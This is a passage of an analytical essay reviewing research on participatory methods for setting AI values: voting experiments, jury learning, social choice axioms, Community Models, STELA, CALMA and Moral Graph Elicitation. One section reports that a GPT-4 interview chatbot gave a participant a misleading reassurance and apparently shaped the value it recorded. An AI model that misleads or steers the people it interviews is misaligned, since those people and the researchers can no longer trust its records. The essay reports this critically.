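The team's documents describe the simpler method inconsistently. Both the paper and the earlier report refer to "ranked voting", and the earlier report describes it as a simple preferential vote. But the paper's methods section describes weighted voting, in which people split their voting power among the options in any proportions they like. The simpler method was almost certainly weighted voting, because the results for all four versions give the share of tokens people assigned to each option, which a ranking would not produce.

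The voting method had a limited effect on the results. In the first round, people using quadratic voting gave about 15 per cent of their tokens to the proposal to use additional information about the user, compared with about 27 per cent under the simpler method. The overall difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.02, so a gap this large would appear about twice in 100 experiments if the method made no difference), but not when the analysis allowed for an interaction with voting power. Tracking the user's preferences received the largest average share in all four versions. Among the blind participants, the method made no significant difference. The researchers call the effect of unequal voting power in that round significant, but its p-value was 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

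Opinions of the process differed more. Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale, and those who used it with equal tokens were the most likely to say the method meaningfully included their voice. People with equal tokens were much less worried about unexpected outcomes. However, participants rated quadratic voting lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. There were more than twenty ratings, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Sharma and colleagues write that equal power made the process feel more decisive, but the coefficient printed beside that claim is negative.

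They also conclude that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have done. The experiment could not show this, because it had no one-person-one-vote condition. Compared with weighted voting, quadratic voting may even give such participants less influence. Suppose 20 people each put all 100 of their tokens on one option, while 80 others spread theirs evenly over the remaining three. With weighted voting, the minority's option gets three-quarters as many votes as each of its rivals. With quadratic voting it gets 43 per cent as many, because each additional vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last. The usual argument for quadratic voting assumes that people can save tokens on one issue and use them on another, but participants here had only one issue to vote on.

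The discussions also produced ideas that none of the four proposals covered. People in both rounds wanted the image generator to offer several pictures to choose from. Some people in the Global South thought a picture of a female nurse was simply accurate for their country, and were more bothered by how close she was standing to the CEO.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment on the same platform, in which 114 participants in the United States voted on how a language model should summarise a video of a 2020 presidential debate. The researchers conclude that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes, but the proposal to give more specific facts received the largest average share of tokens in all four versions of the vote. Participants rated political equality 0.8 points higher when everyone had the same number of tokens.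 In both experiments, the design of the vote had a clearer effect on how people felt about it than on which proposal came first.

### Choosing a jury

Polis derives its groups from the votes, whereas in jury learning the designer chooses which groups are represented and in what proportion. Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced the method in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as detecting abusive comments, where people disagree about the right answer. An ordinary classifier learns from the majority label, so training discards a minority's views even when the comments are aimed at that minority.

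Jury learning trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system selects raters who fit the description, predicts each one's judgement and combines the predictions into a verdict. As with the food charity, predictions stand in for people's votes, but here the designer decides the makeup of the jury.

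Suppose 80 per cent of Deaf raters and 20 per cent of other raters would find a certain joke offensive. If one rater in a hundred is Deaf, only about 21 per cent of all raters object and the joke stays up. On a jury of twelve with eight Deaf members, about seven jurors would be expected to object, enough to remove the joke. The designer can see in advance how the jury's makeup affects the verdict, which is hard with an ordinary classifier that averages all raters together.

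Gordon, Lam and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to put together their own juries. The moderators chose diverse juries, which changed 14 per cent of the classifications, though that figure doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements. The people whose predicted judgements filled the seats did not help choose the jury. A prediction of what a Deaf rater would say may also be wrong, especially if the data include few Deaf raters.

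### What voting theory can guarantee

All these methods favour some people's votes over others', and social choice theory offers a way to compare them. Its usual approach is to write down properties that a fair voting rule should have, known as axioms, and check which rules satisfy them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply this to whole AI systems. They treat a system as a function $f$ that takes a user's question $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1,\dots,P_n$ of $n$ stakeholders, and gives an answer

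$$Y = f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n)$$

Several familiar axioms then have a meaning for chatbots. Unanimity requires that if every stakeholder prefers one possible answer to another, the system does not give the worse one. The majority criterion requires the same when more than half of them prefer it. Participation requires that nobody is worse off for having stated their preferences:

$$f(X, P_1,\dots,P_n) \succeq_i f(X, P_1,\dots,P_{i-1},P_{i+1},\dots,P_n)$$

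The symbol $\succeq_i$ means that stakeholder $i$ likes the answer on the left at least as much as the one on the right. A system could break this rule if, for example, a company used people's stated preferences to sell them things more effectively.

Some axioms guarantee less than their names suggest. Anonymity means the system treats all stakeholders alike, so a chatbot that ignores everyone satisfies it. It also rules out giving more weight to the people an answer affects most. Pareto efficiency means the system never gives an answer if another would please someone more and nobody less. This can still allow an answer that is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for all the others.

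Group-aware consensus satisfies some of these axioms and breaks others. It is anonymous, since swapping two voters' names changes nothing. It deliberately breaks the majority criterion. Suppose 80 per cent of voters are in a large group and the rest are in a small one. Everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one agrees with a statement, while 30 per cent of the large group and all of the small one agree with its rival. Then 56 per cent of voters support only the first statement, but it scores 0 and the rival scores 0.30. The method can also break the participation criterion. If one more supporter of the winning statement joins and this causes the software to split a group, another statement may win instead.

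Bachmann and colleagues also discuss proportionality, under which a group with a fifth of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least a fifth of the decisions. They suggest choosing a constitution through an election with several winners, where the candidates are values and the winning set becomes the constitution. A Deaf minority with 20 per cent of the votes might then be entitled to two rules out of ten, even if the majority disliked both. Group-aware consensus would let that minority block rules it dislikes, but would not guarantee it any rules of its own. Which is better depends on whether the minority mainly fears harm from the system or needs something from it. Bachmann and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trained a model on rules chosen by the public, gives no formal guarantee of either kind.

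Language models are too unpredictable for anyone to prove that they always satisfy an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often the models break it. A tester could run a system on many questions with and without the stakeholders' preferences. If the stakeholders all prefer the answers it gave without their input, it has broken an axiom. This test would need suitable benchmarks, which the researchers leave for future work, and a reliable way to tell which answer each stakeholder prefers.

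The axioms take the list of stakeholders as given. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who belongs on it and how much weight each person deserves, and suggest that a council advised by experts could decide the weights. They also leave the company that builds the system out of the model, because the company ultimately chooses $f$. A voting rule can therefore satisfy every axiom and still have no effect if the company doesn't use the result.

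### Community Models

Before high-scoring statements can become rules, someone has to decide how many to keep and how to apply them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, has built open-source software that lets any community do this for itself. CIP's *Community Models* describes how the software works and what happened when several communities tried it.

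Members of a community propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals in Polis. The software groups members with similar opinions and forms the constitution from only the principles with high support in every group. Unlike Constitutional AI, the method involves no further training. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before replying. A community can therefore use an existing model and change its principles without training a new one.

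CIP reports on three communities. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a chatbot that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technical ideas with local examples. Nigerian social media influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions before outside help. The third group, the Second Life Project, is made up of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole officers what they hear, so standard advice to talk to a professional may put these people at risk. Under their constitution, the chatbot was always to recommend contacting a lawyer rather than a parole officer. CIP thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed this.

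All three communities finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but members often didn't use it much afterwards. CIP's explanation is that someone using a personal chatbot can tell it what they want, and an ordinary commercial model will usually comply. It now thinks community rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't change themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage software.

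Many principles were also too abstract to be much help. People readily agreed that a chatbot should be fair or respectful, but found it harder to say what that meant for a particular answer or where existing models went wrong. The scoring method may have made this worse, since vague statements are the easiest for every group to support. CIP suggests starting from specific questions that current models answer badly for the community. It also suggests side-by-side comparisons with other models to help show whether the constitutions improved the answers.

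## How can discussion bring out a community's norms?

CIP advised communities writing rules for a chatbot to start from questions that current models answer badly. A focus group can do this, with a moderator who shows a few people a chatbot's answer, asks what they think of it and presses them for reasons. Unlike Polis users, the participants can reply to one another. The method suits norms that people have never put into words, because it is often easier to say what is wrong with an answer than to write a rule from scratch.

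*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used such discussions to write rules for chatbots. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, held the discussions between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and nine Latina/o/x people. The researchers wanted to know what harm participants saw in chatbots' answers, and how rules drawn from the discussions would differ from those developers write. Because they chose people specifically from these groups (a purposive sample), the results can't be used to estimate what Americans in general think.

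### From expert themes to eight discussions

To give the groups something to discuss, Bergman and colleagues recruited four experts on abuse aimed at minorities, with backgrounds such as journalism and civil rights law, and assigned each a community. The experts listed themes and examples of hostile language, such as calling Latina/o/x people "illegals".

The researchers turned each theme into an instruction for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model not yet trained to follow instructions. The model wrote both sides of a conversation in which a user coaxes a chatbot into an offensive reply. This is a form of automated red teaming, where people use one model to try to provoke bad behaviour from another. Most instructions asked for veiled or well-meaning remarks instead of open abuse.

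Chinchilla produced hundreds of dialogues for each theme, and the researchers read them in random order until they found at least one that seemed borderline. They avoided the worst dialogues, partly to spare the participants and partly because an obviously vile reply gives people little to discuss. They also shortened some dialogues, combined others and toned down the wording.

Each community had two focus groups of four to six people. Before the session, participants spent about half an hour on a survey. They rated six to nine dialogues on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and could explain each rating in their own words. They then met by video for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, who took them through the same dialogues and asked them to give their reasons and respond to one another. After discussing each dialogue, they rated it again without seeing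 the others' ratings. They received $150 for the two hours.

The moderator did not ask anyone to reach agreement. In each community's first session, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the replies when preparing dialogues for the second session.

The two sets of ratings could have shown how often discussion changed people's minds, but the paper's main text gives no results for either.

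### What discussion adds to a rating

One dialogue for the Southeast Asian groups concerned financial aid. A user asks what a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley costs, and the chatbot says about $18,000 a year plus $28,000 for living expenses. The user, who is from a rural part of Southeast Asia, asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says they would probably be eligible. When the user adds that they have a degree and have worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot says they are not eligible because they no longer count as underprivileged.

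If a participant gave this reply two points out of seven, the low score could be about the tone, the missing evidence or the conclusion, and each fault calls for a different rule. In the discussion, one participant objected to the chatbot's certainty, saying it should have admitted that it couldn't "make a determination from [its] vantage point" and sent the user to somebody who could. Another worried about the effect on users who believed the reply, since it might discourage someone for whom cost was a serious obstacle to further study. Developers' rulesets also tell chatbots to avoid unqualified advice, but participants explained why bad advice might do more damage to someone from a minority.

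Other objections, which a fact-checker might not have raised, drew on what participants knew about their own circumstances. In an African American group, the chatbot had attributed the shortage of Black people in technology to their poorer access to computers and the internet. One participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". Women who read a reply about the wage gap thought it might be accurate overall, but said it overlooked women who cannot have children or choose not to.

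Ratings alone would not have shown these reasons, but a discussion may not have been needed to obtain them. The survey had already asked people to write down their reasons, and the main text doesn't compare what they wrote alone with what they said in the group. A cheaper survey with open questions might have led to many of the same rules.

### From a remark to a rule

Two of the researchers took notes during the sessions and analysed the notes separately. They sorted participants' remarks into approval of a reply, objections to one, suggestions for a better one and comments on the study itself. Only the objections and suggestions became rules. For example, a participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Although the participant was talking about one reply, the rule covers every conversation,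 even when the user has asked for blunt criticism.

The two researchers then compared their lists and kept rules that only one of them had found. This made the ruleset more complete, but also meant that one remark noticed by one researcher could be enough for a rule. Participants did not vote on the rules, so nobody knows how many would have supported each one.

Finally, the researchers merged similar rules from different sessions. Three communities had produced a rule about assumptions:

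- **Latina/o/x:** The chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences.
- **Women:** It should not make "too many assumptions" about users or what they want.
- **Southeast Asian:** It should not assume the user's preferences.

The merged rule forbids the chatbot from assuming anything about the user, such as their identity, preferences or intentions, unless they have stated it explicitly. It is clearer than the originals but stricter than the women's version, which allowed some assumptions. If the parents of a deaf baby asked for advice, the merged rule would rightly stop the chatbot from assuming that they can hear. It might also stop the chatbot from guessing that they are new to the subject, although a reasonable guess could save them several questions.

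The process produced 38 rules. Four experts, one for each community, checked whether the rules were clear and faithful to what participants had said. A second review covered safety, the law and human rights, and found some tension with the participants' wishes. The researchers left its suggestions out of the ruleset because that review was not meant to represent those wishes. None of the four stages (preparing dialogues, discussion, rule writing and expert review) included asking participants to approve the finished rules.

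### How the rules differ from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their ruleset with three developer rulesets as they stood in 2023: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Two of the researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories and settled their disagreements through discussion. A rule could belong to more than one category, so the 38 STELA rules produced 47 category assignments, or codings. The table gives each category's share of a ruleset's codings.

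| What the rules ask of the chatbot | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: take no sides | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful: give useful information and context | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Considerate: be polite and mindful of feelings | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble: allow for uncertainty and avoid assumptions | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual: give correct information | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
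| Harmless: do not threaten, demean or endanger people | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest: do not deceive or pretend to be human | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Formal: keep a professional distance | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Deferential: obey and do not seek power | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting: uphold human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Impartiality is the largest category in STELA but is almost absent from the developers' rules. Participants objected to replies that favoured or slighted a group, or that treated one culture as the norm. One Latina/o/x participant said it would be very strange for a chatbot to introduce the United States by mentioning its reputation for gun violence, and thought other countries were often introduced in that sort of way.

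One of the participants' rules was that the chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues and note clearly if the facts strongly favour one side. Several people said it should never sacrifice truth for politeness. Participants repeatedly complained that the chatbot gave no sources, and nearly all the communities wanted it to sound less certain about complicated subjects.

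Some rules came from a single community. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants did not want it to denigrate a group's customs. All four communities wanted accurate information with reliable sources, and none wanted the chatbot to express personal opinions or repeat stereotypes.

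The percentages for individual communities are less informative because they rest on few codings. Consideration accounts for four of the 12 women's 21 codings and none of the nine Latina/o/x participants' 21, and one talkative participant could have caused much of that difference. Bergman and colleagues also write that the African American groups produced more rules about helpfulness than the others, but in their own figures, those groups have five such codings and the Southeast Asian groups have eight.

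### Do the differences come from the people or the procedure?

The choice of dialogues limited what participants could object to. The researchers had looked for offensive speech about the four communities and removed the worst of it. Participants were not there to discuss a chatbot that leaked private data, gave instructions for a weapon or tried to gain power. So the lack of rules about privacy or existential risk doesn't show that participants didn't care about these issues.

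The share for harmlessness was low for a similar reason, as there were few threats or slurs to complain about. Dialogues about race, gender and migration may also have prompted more requests for balance than dialogues about cooking would have. Asking the first groups what was missing helped a little, but the new dialogues went through the same selection.

Collective Constitutional AI provides a partial check on STELA's findings, because its participants could propose principles on any subject. According to Anthropic, they asked for balanced, objective information reflecting all sides, which had no close match in the company's own constitution. The wish for impartiality therefore also appeared with different people and a different method. But participants also proposed a principle about respecting human rights, so the absence of such rules from STELA probably has more to do with its dialogues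 than with a lack of interest in rights.

The categories may also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers count a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial, ethnic or religious groups as impartial, but discuss the Claude rules on freedom from discrimination and equal treatment under human rights. These demands are closely related, and different categories might have put them together.

Merging the rules also affected the percentages, because the combined ruleset counted a request only once even if several communities made it. Adding up the four communities' separate codings gives a total of 99. Helpfulness then comes first with 20 per cent, while impartiality has 18 per cent and harmlessness 8 per cent. This changes the order at the top, but impartiality is still far more common than in any of the developers' rulesets.

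A developer's ruleset is also only part of what shapes a model. The original version of Constitutional AI used written principles to train the model to avoid harm, and human ratings to train it to be helpful. A ruleset written to prevent harm would contain many rules about harm, and its contents don't show how much the company valued helpfulness. STELA did not assign harm and helpfulness to separate methods.

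Discussions like these are better for finding particular objections than for measuring priorities. The point about services to Black schools is useful to a developer even if only one participant made it, but a percentage based on 47 codings could change considerably with different dialogues. Bergman and colleagues do not claim that their ruleset is exhaustive or that another team would get the same statistics, but they do expect that other researchers could confirm or complicate the main themes.

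### Rules without a model

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules. They write that it is not yet known whether community rules reduce harm more effectively than developers' rules. Such rules can also be hard to apply, because the people who judge a model's answers may come from other backgrounds and read a rule differently, and because two rules may conflict, for example when the harmless answer is less helpful.

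No later study appears to have trained a model on the STELA rules either. The closest work, *Beyond Preferences* (2026), derives a constitution from the reasons people write for preferring one answer to another, or from the general values they want a model to follow. A language model rewords these as candidate principles. This keeps some of the reasoning that ratings leave out, but participants don't discuss anything with one another. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites STELA as an example of a community-centred method, but uses community input to test health chatbots in India.

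It is also unclear what kind of chatbot the rules are for. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, criticise STELA for seeking universal principles that aren't tied to a particular use. One STELA rule is that a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. This makes sense for a chatbot that advises voters, but a video game character may need to greet the player as an old friend. Peter and Devlin consider both uses.

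They also object that the researchers merged the participants' contributions into one set of rules, leaving little room for conflicting views. They approve of the small, well-paid groups and the time for debate, but still classify the project as consultation because participants had no power over the final model. Bergman and colleagues concede much of this. They say their process was not fully deliberative, because participants did not have to reach a consensus, or fully participatory, because participants did not propose the rules or talk directly to the chatbot.

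### Letting participants name what matters

In a later method, participants do talk to the chatbot. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists STELA among the methods that still give researchers too much influence, since STELA's participants judged selected dialogues on themes chosen in advance. *CALMA* instead asks a community to name the axes that matter for a particular use of a model, or dimensions along which answers can differ, such as how difficult they are to read. Choosing an axis is separate from deciding where on it an answer should fall. Deaf signers and hearing parents might agree that answers about deafness differ in how medical they are, but still disagree about how medical they should be.

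CALMA has four steps. Participants first learn about the planned use and practise the method on examples from an unrelated subject, so that the examples don't suggest answers. Next they talk to the model about whatever they like within the planned use. They then label the values they see in its replies and group related labels. Finally they meet to compare labels, agree on what each one means and choose the most important.

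The labelling follows grounded theory, in which categories come from the material instead of a list drawn up beforehand. Bergman and colleagues used a similar method for their rules, but the researchers did the sorting.

The training is included because people inexperienced with AI may struggle to say what they want from a language model. In an earlier account of the method, *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, Raman (2024) argues that unfamiliarity with AI limits what people can contribute to its design.

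The pilot concerned a history assistant for secondary school students. One group had 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and the other had 15 professionals from India. Six of the MIT students and 12 of the professionals took part in the final discussions. The model was instructed to help students in India, so the Indian group was closer to the intended users, though neither group was made up of school students or their teachers.

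The participants picked very different topics. Those at MIT asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, for example, while the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Everyone also labelled a few of the same replies. One described Thanksgiving as a harvest festival that goes back to a meal the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag people in 1621. The MIT group's labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "incomplete" and "racially biased". A single quality rating would not have shown why people disagreed.

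A shared label could also hide disagreement. Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian participants emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students emphasised race and cultural framing. Soni and colleagues therefore warn against counting labels or clustering them automatically before participants have explained what they mean by them.

In the discussions, each participant first ranked and defined three attributes, then looked at a map on which the researchers had placed labels with similar meanings close together. Participants presented their choices, and each group worked out a final list. The MIT group ended up with six axes and the Indian group with 11. The table lines them up as the researchers did, although some of the pairs are only loosely related.

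| MIT students | Professionals from India |
|---|---|
| Cultural context: how events affected different groups | Inclusiveness: different perspectives, such as those of coloniser and colonised |
| Sources | Facts and power: accurate, cited claims and the interests connected with them |
| Empathy | Emotion: compassion for the user and the people discussed |
| Reading level | Complexity |
| Geographical breadth | Specificity |
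| Confidence: admitting what the model does not know | Misleading: avoiding oversimplification |
| | Prescriptiveness, school of thought, completeness, citation and false premises |

The discussion of geographical breadth shows how an example can refine a preference. One participant thought that an American student who asks about the first president should obviously be told about George Washington, but that the question of who invented printing concerns the whole world, so the answer should cover more than the West. Another had been taught at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press and learned only later about earlier printing in Korea and China. A general rule to give locally relevant answers would work for the question about the president but not for the one about printing.

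Soni and colleagues conclude that the CALMA pilot revealed priorities missing from standard benchmarks. That is plausible for one axis, the school of thought behind an answer. The Indian group thought teachers might want to change it so that students could explore different interpretations. Other axes are more familiar, since participants in STELA had also asked for sources, several perspectives and more humility. STELA's ready-made dialogues can't be the only reason for those requests, because people in the CALMA pilot chose their own questions. However, both studies dealt largely with contested history or social questions, where such requests are most likely.

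The researchers still influenced the results. Early in the pilot, participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe the parts of an answer rather than its values. The researchers changed the training, and the participants' labels became more like the ones the researchers were looking for. Some training was clearly necessary, but it makes the process less open-ended than its description suggests.

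Practical problems also affected the two lists. The Indian group met online, was twice as large as the MIT group and lost time to technical difficulties. Its list contains overlapping axes, such as completeness and specificity. The MIT group met in person and had more time for its definitions. Men were over-represented in both groups. Soni and colleagues say the participants were not a representative sample and the axes should not be taken as any community's preferences.

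MIT participants found the discussion helpful for reaching consensus, but the Indian group was divided. Some blamed a lack of time, and others blamed their own inflexibility. As in STELA, the procedure recorded individual views before and after the discussion, but the paper gives no figures for how far they changed. Soni and colleagues warn that a group can reproduce society's inequalities, so quieter or less powerful members may go unheard. They suggest smaller sessions for people with particular experiences.

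The axes were kept separate from the positions on them to make agreement easier. People who disagree about colonial history, for example, can still agree that an answer should reveal its perspective. One participant was relieved not to have to reach political consensus with strangers, but still found it hard to keep politics out, because people tend to notice a quality in an answer when they have a position on it.

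Soni and colleagues did not train a model either. They suggest using the definitions and labelled conversations to build training data, then asking people from the same community to compare the resulting model with one trained on conventional data.

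## Can a method find the values behind people's opinions?

In the CALMA pilot, people could agree on which qualities of an answer mattered and still disagree about how much of each they wanted. A vote on a chatbot's rules can also hide agreement, because people vote based on both what they want to happen and whether they expect the rule to achieve it. Suppose a proposed rule tells a chatbot to describe cochlear implants before sign language, and two parents both want deaf children to become fluent in a language early. One parent votes for the rule because they think it will help, and the other votes against it because they think it will delay signing.

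Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, call this mixture "normative-empirical conflation". They write person $h$'s support for an action $a$, such as adopting a rule, as

$$\phi(h,a)=\sum_f \phi(h,f)\,\Delta p_h(f\mid a)$$

Here $\phi(h,f)$ is how much the person wants a possible future $f$, and $\Delta p_h(f\mid a)$ is how much they expect the action to change its probability. Suppose both parents give early fluency a value of 1, but one expects the rule to raise the probability of early fluency by ten percentage points and the other expects it to lower it by ten. Their support for the rule is then +0.1 and −0.1. Their votes then look like a conflict of values, even though both want the same thing. People with different values can also appear to share them, because they may back the same rule while expecting opposite results from it.

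Konya and colleagues describe a rater who wants a chatbot to improve the survival chances of a user in a health crisis, so she prefers the answers she thinks will do that. If she is wrong, her ratings will train the model on her mistakes. Two methods from 2024 are meant to avoid this. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about the values underneath their opinions. In Chain of Alignment, the public chooses the outcomes and experts predict which rules will achieve them.

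### From a slogan to a value card

Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute developed Moral Graph Elicitation with funding from OpenAI's grant programme. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value under this definition.

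In their trial, participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT:

- **Abortion:** A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- **Parenting:** A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do homework.
- **Weapons:** Someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It used the answers to write a value card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to, and participants could ask for changes. The lists are meant to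 be more precise than a single word such as "honesty", which could become a card about admitting the limits of the evidence or a different one about speaking from the heart.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. When a card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead, and 95 per cent thought it represented them well.

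They print one interview in full, about the abortion question. The participant's first answer, which their software had rated the most ideological, was that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because life is sacred and abortion is murder. Asked about her own decisions, the participant said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college and would have had an abortion, but her faith had matured since then and she had changed her mind. She remembered how scared she had been, and said she now thought of how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance.

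The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, explaining that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values and would not guide conversations with all users. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

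That reassurance was misleading. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, the goal was one model for people of every ideology and culture. The card also mentioned feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had not brought up, and omitted her fear and her concern for others. The chatbot appears to have shaped the value it recorded. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it uncovered more than a slogan, and it did draw out an experience that a vote would have missed.

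One interview can't show how often this happened. Most participants endorsed their cards, but people may also endorse a flattering summary of themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are hard to fake when a person must connect them to choices they have made. This requirement protects better against slogans than against a persuasive interviewer. Some of the same researchers warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted. Their warning is about methods that record values as free text, but it applies to interviews too. They list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

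### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues asked whether the value on one card is wiser than the value on another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. They chose this over ranking the cards by popularity or by agreement across groups, as Polis does. They argue that such rankings would ignore the circumstances in which a value applies and any moral learning people have done. By their definition, value A is wiser than value B if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B in that context. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with other concerns.

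People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another. In one story, a parent who tried to instil discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and was asked whether the person had become wiser. If most readers said yes and few thought the change went the other way, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. Participants saw no gain in wisdom between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so no arrow connects those two cards.

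The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from cards that themselves rank highly. In a common version, the score of card $v$ is

$$s(v)=1+0.85\sum_{u\to v}\frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where the sum covers every card $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose three cards that nothing points to each have one arrow to card A, and A has one arrow to card D. The three cards score 1, A scores 3.55 and D scores 4.02. D comes first with a single arrow, because it inherits the support for A.

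This works only if a card wiser than A is also wiser than the cards A improved on. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for one step but needs more research. The result also depends heavily on individual arrows, so a handful of people could decide which card came first. The 500 participants read three stories each, which gives at most about 1,500 judgements for a graph with 100 arrows, or 15 per arrow on average.

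The stories may also have influenced readers, because GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people, and they hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. Researchers could also test for this influence by showing a second group the same pairs of values with the stories reversed.

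A deeper objection is that calling a value "wiser" assumes a theory of value. Klingefjord and colleagues treat following the word of a religious leader as a rule, and suggest that the value behind it may be helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. For a believer who thinks obedience matters in itself, this changes the view rather than clarifying it. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else the participant cares about. The top card on the religious branch of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises the individual's conscience and relationship with their faith.

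Edelman and colleagues reply that a theory can specify the structure of values without specifying their content, much as a grammar constrains sentences but does not decide what people say. They add that every method needs some theory, because someone has to choose which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first is less convincing, because a theory that can't represent obedience to an authority does limit which values people can express.

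### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and together they produced a graph with 85 distinct cards. Some Republicans and Democrats who started from different cards agreed that a third card was wiser than either. On abortion, participants broadly agreed that helping a confused person engage with their confusion is better than encouraging them to follow their intuition.

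It is uncertain how much disagreement this resolves. Two people who accept that card may still disagree about whether the chatbot should tell the girl where the nearest clinic is. The researchers left out arrows on which opinion was divided, but by the institute's count these were only two of the 71 candidates with enough votes. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and suggest a vote or separate models for those.

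In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants said the process had represented them well, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. The researchers showed participants their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their card was in a fair position. The paper's abstract reports this as 89 per cent finding the final graph fair, although each person was asked about only three of its cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute cautions that participants were judging only the process, and expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

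For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, one about rules for a chatbot in general and the other about the abortion question. The interviews scored higher on every survey question that applied to both methods. But talking about one's own life differs from voting on strangers' statements in many ways, so the graph may have contributed little to the higher scores.

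One value, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements, though it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. It was the most common value among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, appearing in about 13 of 60 such conversations (22 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues treat these women as having relevant expertise, and see the rise as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts beforehand. They write in the abstract that this happens "often", but their detailed evidence concerns only this value. That evidence shows that the ranking method affects which value wins, but the claim that the winning value is wiser depends on accepting the researchers' definition of "wiser".

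### Six criteria for the result

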